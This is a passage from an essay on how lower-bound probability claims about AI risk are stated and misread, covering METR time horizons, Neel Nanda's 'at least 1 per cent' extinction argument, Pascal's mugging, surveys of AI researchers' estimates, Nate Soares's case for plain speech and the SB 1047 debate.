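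A high score on METR's tasks is also not a lower bound on how well a model will do in an ordinary job. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. Faisal gives Naam's horizons for real work at an 80 per cent success rate as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The estimates from the chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly six to nine hours. The comparison is rough because those estimates are extrapolations, but OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original kind of task. METR warns that horizons probably vary enormously from one kind of work to another.

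### Whose mistake was it?

Readers who take 2052 as the date when AI would arrive, rather than the latest likely date, will think AI is further off. Readers who take 16 hours as Mythos Preview's exact horizon will often underestimate the model, though they could also overestimate it because the interval includes shorter horizons.

Cotra's readers have a better excuse than Blockchain.News. She gave a probability for each date and called the result a rough central estimate, so quoting her more carefully wouldn't have prevented the dispute. She could have separately listed the date by which each method would become affordable, said which of those dates were upper bounds, and then given her own forecast. Blockchain.News included METR's "at least" and the interval in its article but left them out of the headline.

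But even if a headline had kept "at least", readers could still have wrongly concluded that 10 hours was impossible. METR could have prevented both mistakes by writing that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and that the true figure was probably between 8.5 and 55 hours.

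## The argument that even a one per cent risk is enough

The simplest way to argue from a lower bound is to concede a low probability to the skeptic. In February 2022 Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, wrote advice for people who introduce newcomers to effective altruism. In *Post 45* (Nanda, 2022), he claimed that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. He thought these probabilities were enough to justify most of what the movement asks people to do.

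Introductions to effective altruism often discussed how much future generations matter. Nanda considered this an unnecessary distraction, because risks of this size matter under most reasonable moral views. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million deaths on average, even without counting anyone who hasn't been born yet.

Speakers like this argument because someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 3 can both use it, and a skeptic can't refute it by arguing the 50 down to 10. Nanda still thought that the 1 per cent figure needed some defence. He called his claims "really weird" and admitted that most smart people don't believe them.

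The wording matters, though. In the discussion of Nanda's post, one commenter objected to people who say "even if there's a 1% chance" without giving evidence, since the real chance might be 0.001 per cent. The commenter did not object to someone acting because they were fairly confident that the chance was at least 1 per cent. Nanda made the second kind of claim when he wrote "at least", so he needed evidence for it.

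Neither wording gives the speaker's best estimate. In September 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quoted Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, as putting the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". He may have become more worried since 2022, or he may have held this view all along. His best estimate is still unclear because "10 per cent or more" is also a lower bound.

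Bengio has called even a 1 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his own estimate, from 2023, of a 20 per cent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". If Bengio meant roughly the same outcome by "extinction" and "catastrophic", a reader who took the 1 per cent for his forecast would be wrong by a factor of about twenty.

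### Pascal's mugging

Critics often call arguments like Nanda's a *Pascal's mugging*. Yudkowsky named it after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. In the mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return.

Let *p* be the chance that the stranger is telling the truth, *V* the value of the reward and *c* the value of the wallet. Someone who goes by expected value should hand over the wallet if:

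p × V > c

Suppose the wallet is worth $100 and the chance is one in a trillion. If the stranger promises a quadrillion dollars, the offer is worth $1,000 on average, so by the formula the victim should hand over the wallet. If the victim becomes more suspicious and lowers *p*, the stranger can promise more.

Almost everyone thinks the victim should keep the wallet. One reason is that nobody can tell a one in a trillion chance from a one in a quadrillion chance, yet the answer depends on which it is. Another is that a victim who considers chances this small would also have to consider absurd possibilities that favour refusing, such as a second stranger who rewards people for it.

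A 1 per cent chance doesn't have these problems. Doctors and insurers deal with chances of that size every day. Nanda said in the same discussion that his argument was about chances like 1 or 0.1 per cent, and that he was much more skeptical of arguments based on chances like one in ten billion.

People were already confusing the two kinds of argument in 2015. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that year asked critics to stop dismissing AI safety research as a Pascal's mugging. It gave an example of what a researcher might believe:

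- There is a 10 per cent chance that people create a superintelligence within 100 years.
- There is a 30 per cent chance that harder and earlier work would solve the safety problem.
- A team of five, working on it for their whole careers, would raise the odds of solving it by a hundredth of that, or 0.3 percentage points.

Multiplying 10 per cent by 0.3 points gives the team a 0.03 per cent chance of making the difference, or 0.006 per cent (about 1 in 17,000) for each member. The post compared this chance to that of one more researcher leading to an earlier cure for malaria, and acknowledged that a critic might find the numbers far too optimistic.

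Commenters replied that the critics hadn't invented the argument they were attacking. One said that most arguments they had heard for reducing existential risk were of this kind. Another quoted a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It described a calculation in which lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of 1 per cent was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives today. One commenter replied that Bostrom denied having put it that way to the journalist, but another had found the argument in one of his papers.

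One reply called Bostrom's calculation a fallback position for defending the work against someone who thinks it almost certainly won't succeed. In other words, it was a conservative bounding argument, and it had become the best-known argument for the work. A commenter warned supporters that they would have to keep explaining that their case was stronger than the one their most prominent academic ally was making.

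Nanda's 1 per cent is the chance of a catastrophe, while Bostrom's billionth of a billionth is how much somebody's work reduces that chance. But a listener who hears "even a small chance is enough, because the stakes are so high" may not notice the difference.

The confusion seems to have lasted. In the 2025 comments under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, the reader who had noticed it in replies to critical blog posts called it "extremely prevalent" and said it made people view advocates very negatively, as if they were using a dishonest trick. Another commenter explained the confusion by saying that people constantly hear "pay attention even if the chance is really small", about all sorts of things, and have learned to ignore it.

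These reports are only anecdotes, and hostile readings are probably common under posts by critics. Some people who held the belief may have been thinking of Bostrom's argument and never have heard Nanda's.

### What AI researchers estimate

The usual source for AI researchers' estimates is a survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2023. She wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 per cent according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Each participant got one of three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. The median answers were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the version.

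*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the version of the question with no deadline, from 1,321 people. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high numbers. On a separate question, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything.

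The survey's 15 per cent response rate is a worry because people who fear AI may be keener to answer. Grace addressed part of this problem by assuming that everyone who dropped out or skipped the question was among the least worried. About 5 per cent of those who started the survey didn't finish it, and at most about 5 per cent of the rest skipped the question. Including them all would move the median to the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5 per cent.

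That calculation is a good example of a floor, but it covers only people who started the survey. If most of the other 85 per cent would have answered "1 per cent", the true median would be 1 per cent. Grace's evidence against this is less direct. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. People who said they had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI also had a median of 5 per cent, so the result didn't depend on a minority with a special interest. Some respondents may also have written "5 per cent" when they meant something much smaller, because they aren't used to giving probabilities.

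For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and existential threats were not the main answer. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4 per cent. This result and Grace's survey could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other, because someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

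Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 she wrote that the results were coming soon. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers to represent researchers. Newer surveys have asked different questions. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in one such survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI.

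In another survey, from late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts a financial loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe, so these figures, though they sound far worse than 5 per cent, are weak evidence about extinction.

People who work on existential risk give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting for leaders in the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The median was 25 per cent, the mean was 34, and the lowest answer was 5. The question covered every cause, not just AI, and people who think the risk is negligible don't usually choose to work on it.

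Some informed people give very low numbers. In a 2022 tournament for experts and skilled forecasters, the middle 90 per cent of estimates of AI extinction risk by 2100 ran from under one in a million to 37 per cent. When Soares wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the issues thought the danger was small, one commenter named a well-known skeptic who had put it at around 1 per cent, and another said they had met educated skeptics who put it at 1 per cent or less. An advocate who tells such people that the risk is "at least 1 per cent" is still using a disputed number.

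Most of the researchers in Grace's survey, though, put the risk well above 1 per cent. The median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean was 16 per cent, so a listener who takes 1 per cent as the typical view in the field would underestimate it by a factor of at least five.

### Soares's case for saying what one believes

Soares thinks people who retreat to "even if the chance is very small" are "doing a bunch of damage". His test is whether a speaker has plainly named the main problem as they see it. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone fails if they talk only about terrorists using AI to make weapons, even if everything they say is true.

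He gave several reasons. Talking about a lesser danger takes time away from the real one and confuses listeners who are trying to work out what is going on. It can also make opponents of people who share the speaker's main fear but dislike the minor regulation being proposed. Listeners also notice when people hold something back, and become suspicious. An advocate who returns a year later to say that everyone is about to die may already have lost the listener's trust.

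Soares's favourite anecdote is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing they said was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares also counted the reactions to his own blunt book, for which he and Yudkowsky sought endorsements from about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and Soares acknowledged that the evidence was partly filtered. The endorsements suggest that a blunt message can impress serious people, but not that it does better than a modest one, since nobody sent a modest version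 of the book to a similar group.

Soares applied the same reasoning to SB 1047, a California bill that, as he described it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to talk openly about extinction and propose tougher rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A friend of his who had helped write the bill concluded that Soares's advice had been wrong, because even the mild version was slightly too controversial.

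Soares drew the opposite lesson. Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had said that AI regulation would put the United States behind China or protect big companies from competition. He took this as a sign that politicians thought such laws were about an ordinary industry. He found that understandable, because asking for annual reports would be a strange response if the people who wrote a bill believed that everyone might die.

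Soares admitted that he and his friend could each fit the veto into what they already believed. His friend later said that the book's endorsements were changing their idea of what people in Washington would accept. Even so, the friend wasn't sure a bolder bill would have been better, since what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

One critic in the comments thought a tougher SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass, because it would have been easier to attack and fewer people would have agreed with it. The critic couldn't see who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it, and surely not the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it. The critic also credited the new openness in Washington almost entirely to improvements in AI, while Soares thought people who spoke bluntly to politicians deserved a good part of the credit.

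Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, not the same one with extra restrictions. He remembered saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, though he admitted this might be hindsight. If he remembered correctly, he and the critic agreed about the bill's chances of passing but disagreed about its purpose. That makes SB 1047 a poor test of whether plain speech persuades legislators.

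Other commenters pointed out that audiences differ. One was annoyed when people treated a contentious claim as obvious, and recommended telling listeners which claims are likely to surprise them. Another, who put the risk nearer 25 per cent than 90, couldn't honestly say "this should stop", because some ways of stopping AI might make things worse. The commenter compared saying so to Iranian leftists demanding an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it.

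None of these replies defends hiding an estimate, and Soares's advice doesn't require a high estimate. One commenter who disagreed with him on many things suggested that a less worried person could say with equal conviction that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

### The chance of making a difference

When people call AI safety a Pascal's mugging, advocates often reply that it can't be one because the risk is high. A forum post in April 2026 argued that this reply doesn't work, however high the risk is.

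Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to rig the coin to land on heaven in exchange for someone's wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but this is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. The wallet's owner should consider how much handing it over would change the odds.

The same goes for someone deciding whether to work on AI safety. If the risk is *r* without their work and *r*′ with it, the benefit depends on *r* − *r*′. Knowing that *r* is at least 1 per cent, or at least 50, doesn't show that the difference is above zero. To persuade someone to change careers, Nanda's pitch therefore also needs the premise that their work would reduce the risk by enough to matter, and that premise is as disputed as the numbers he was trying to avoid.

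The post's author did think that most people's chance of making a difference was high enough, partly because almost anyone is only about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. That is a weak argument by itself, since almost anyone is just as close to the people in charge of everything else. The 2015 post at least gives an estimate of the chance, 1 in 17,000. If that were right, and solving the problem meant that 8 billion people lived instead of died, one career would save about 480,000 lives on average. Even if the chance were a thousand times smaller, the average would be 480 lives. The calculation doesn't depend on trillions of future people, but its inputs are guesses, and a career could also do harm.

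Commenters raised two better points. First, many arguments about AI risk concern what a government should do, and a government has a much better chance than one person of changing the outcome. A lower bound on the risk is more useful in those arguments, although someone still has to show that the policy would work. Second, small contributions add up. If 10,000 people each lower the risk by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, together they lower it by one point. It would be odd to approve of the whole effort but dismiss each person's share as a Pascal's mugging.

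### Defending one number and acting on another

Another complaint is that advocates defend a modest claim when challenged and then act on a much stronger one. Soares himself made a version of this complaint, saying that a vague phrase like "help mitigate extreme risks" lets a speaker "pretend the risks are tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday".

Jacob Coxon made a similar accusation when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, in a post that drew more than 110 million views by Axios' count. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he hears the same people express fear elsewhere. This is one former employee's account, but he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic.

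Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the speaker is asking for. Suppose that mandatory safety tests are again worthwhile if the risk is above 1 per cent, but that halting the most advanced AI projects is worthwhile only above 10 per cent. A speaker whose best estimate is 30 per cent shows a skeptic that the risk is at least 2 per cent. If the speaker then campaigns for tests, the complaint is unfair, because 2 per cent is enough to justify them. If the speaker campaigns for a halt and answers every objection with "even 2 per cent is unacceptable", the complaint is fair, because the speaker hasn't defended the claim that the risk is above 10 per cent.

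The speaker can answer the charge by stating both claims and saying which one supports which policy. For example, they could say, "I think the risk is about 30 per cent, so I want a halt. If you think it's 2 per cent, you should still want tests." Soares's essay has a polite version for talking to a senator, in which the speaker gives their best understanding of the evidence, offers to explain it, and suggests working together in the meantime where their interests overlap.

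The drawback of this answer is that a speaker who states a larger number has to defend it. The 1 per cent argument was attractive because it avoided this. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such numbers aren't based on data and only sound scientific. Grace responds to this kind of criticism that governments have to bet on some guess about the future anyway, and that researchers' guesses at least disprove the idea that nobody in the field is worried.

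Shendruk also made the familiar mistake of treating Hubinger's lower bound as an estimate. She described it as "a one in ten chance", although she later restored "greater than". She also changed the date from within a decade to 2030. Hubinger had said plainly that he was worried, but he had given only a lower bound, so his best estimate could have been 11 per cent or 60 per cent.
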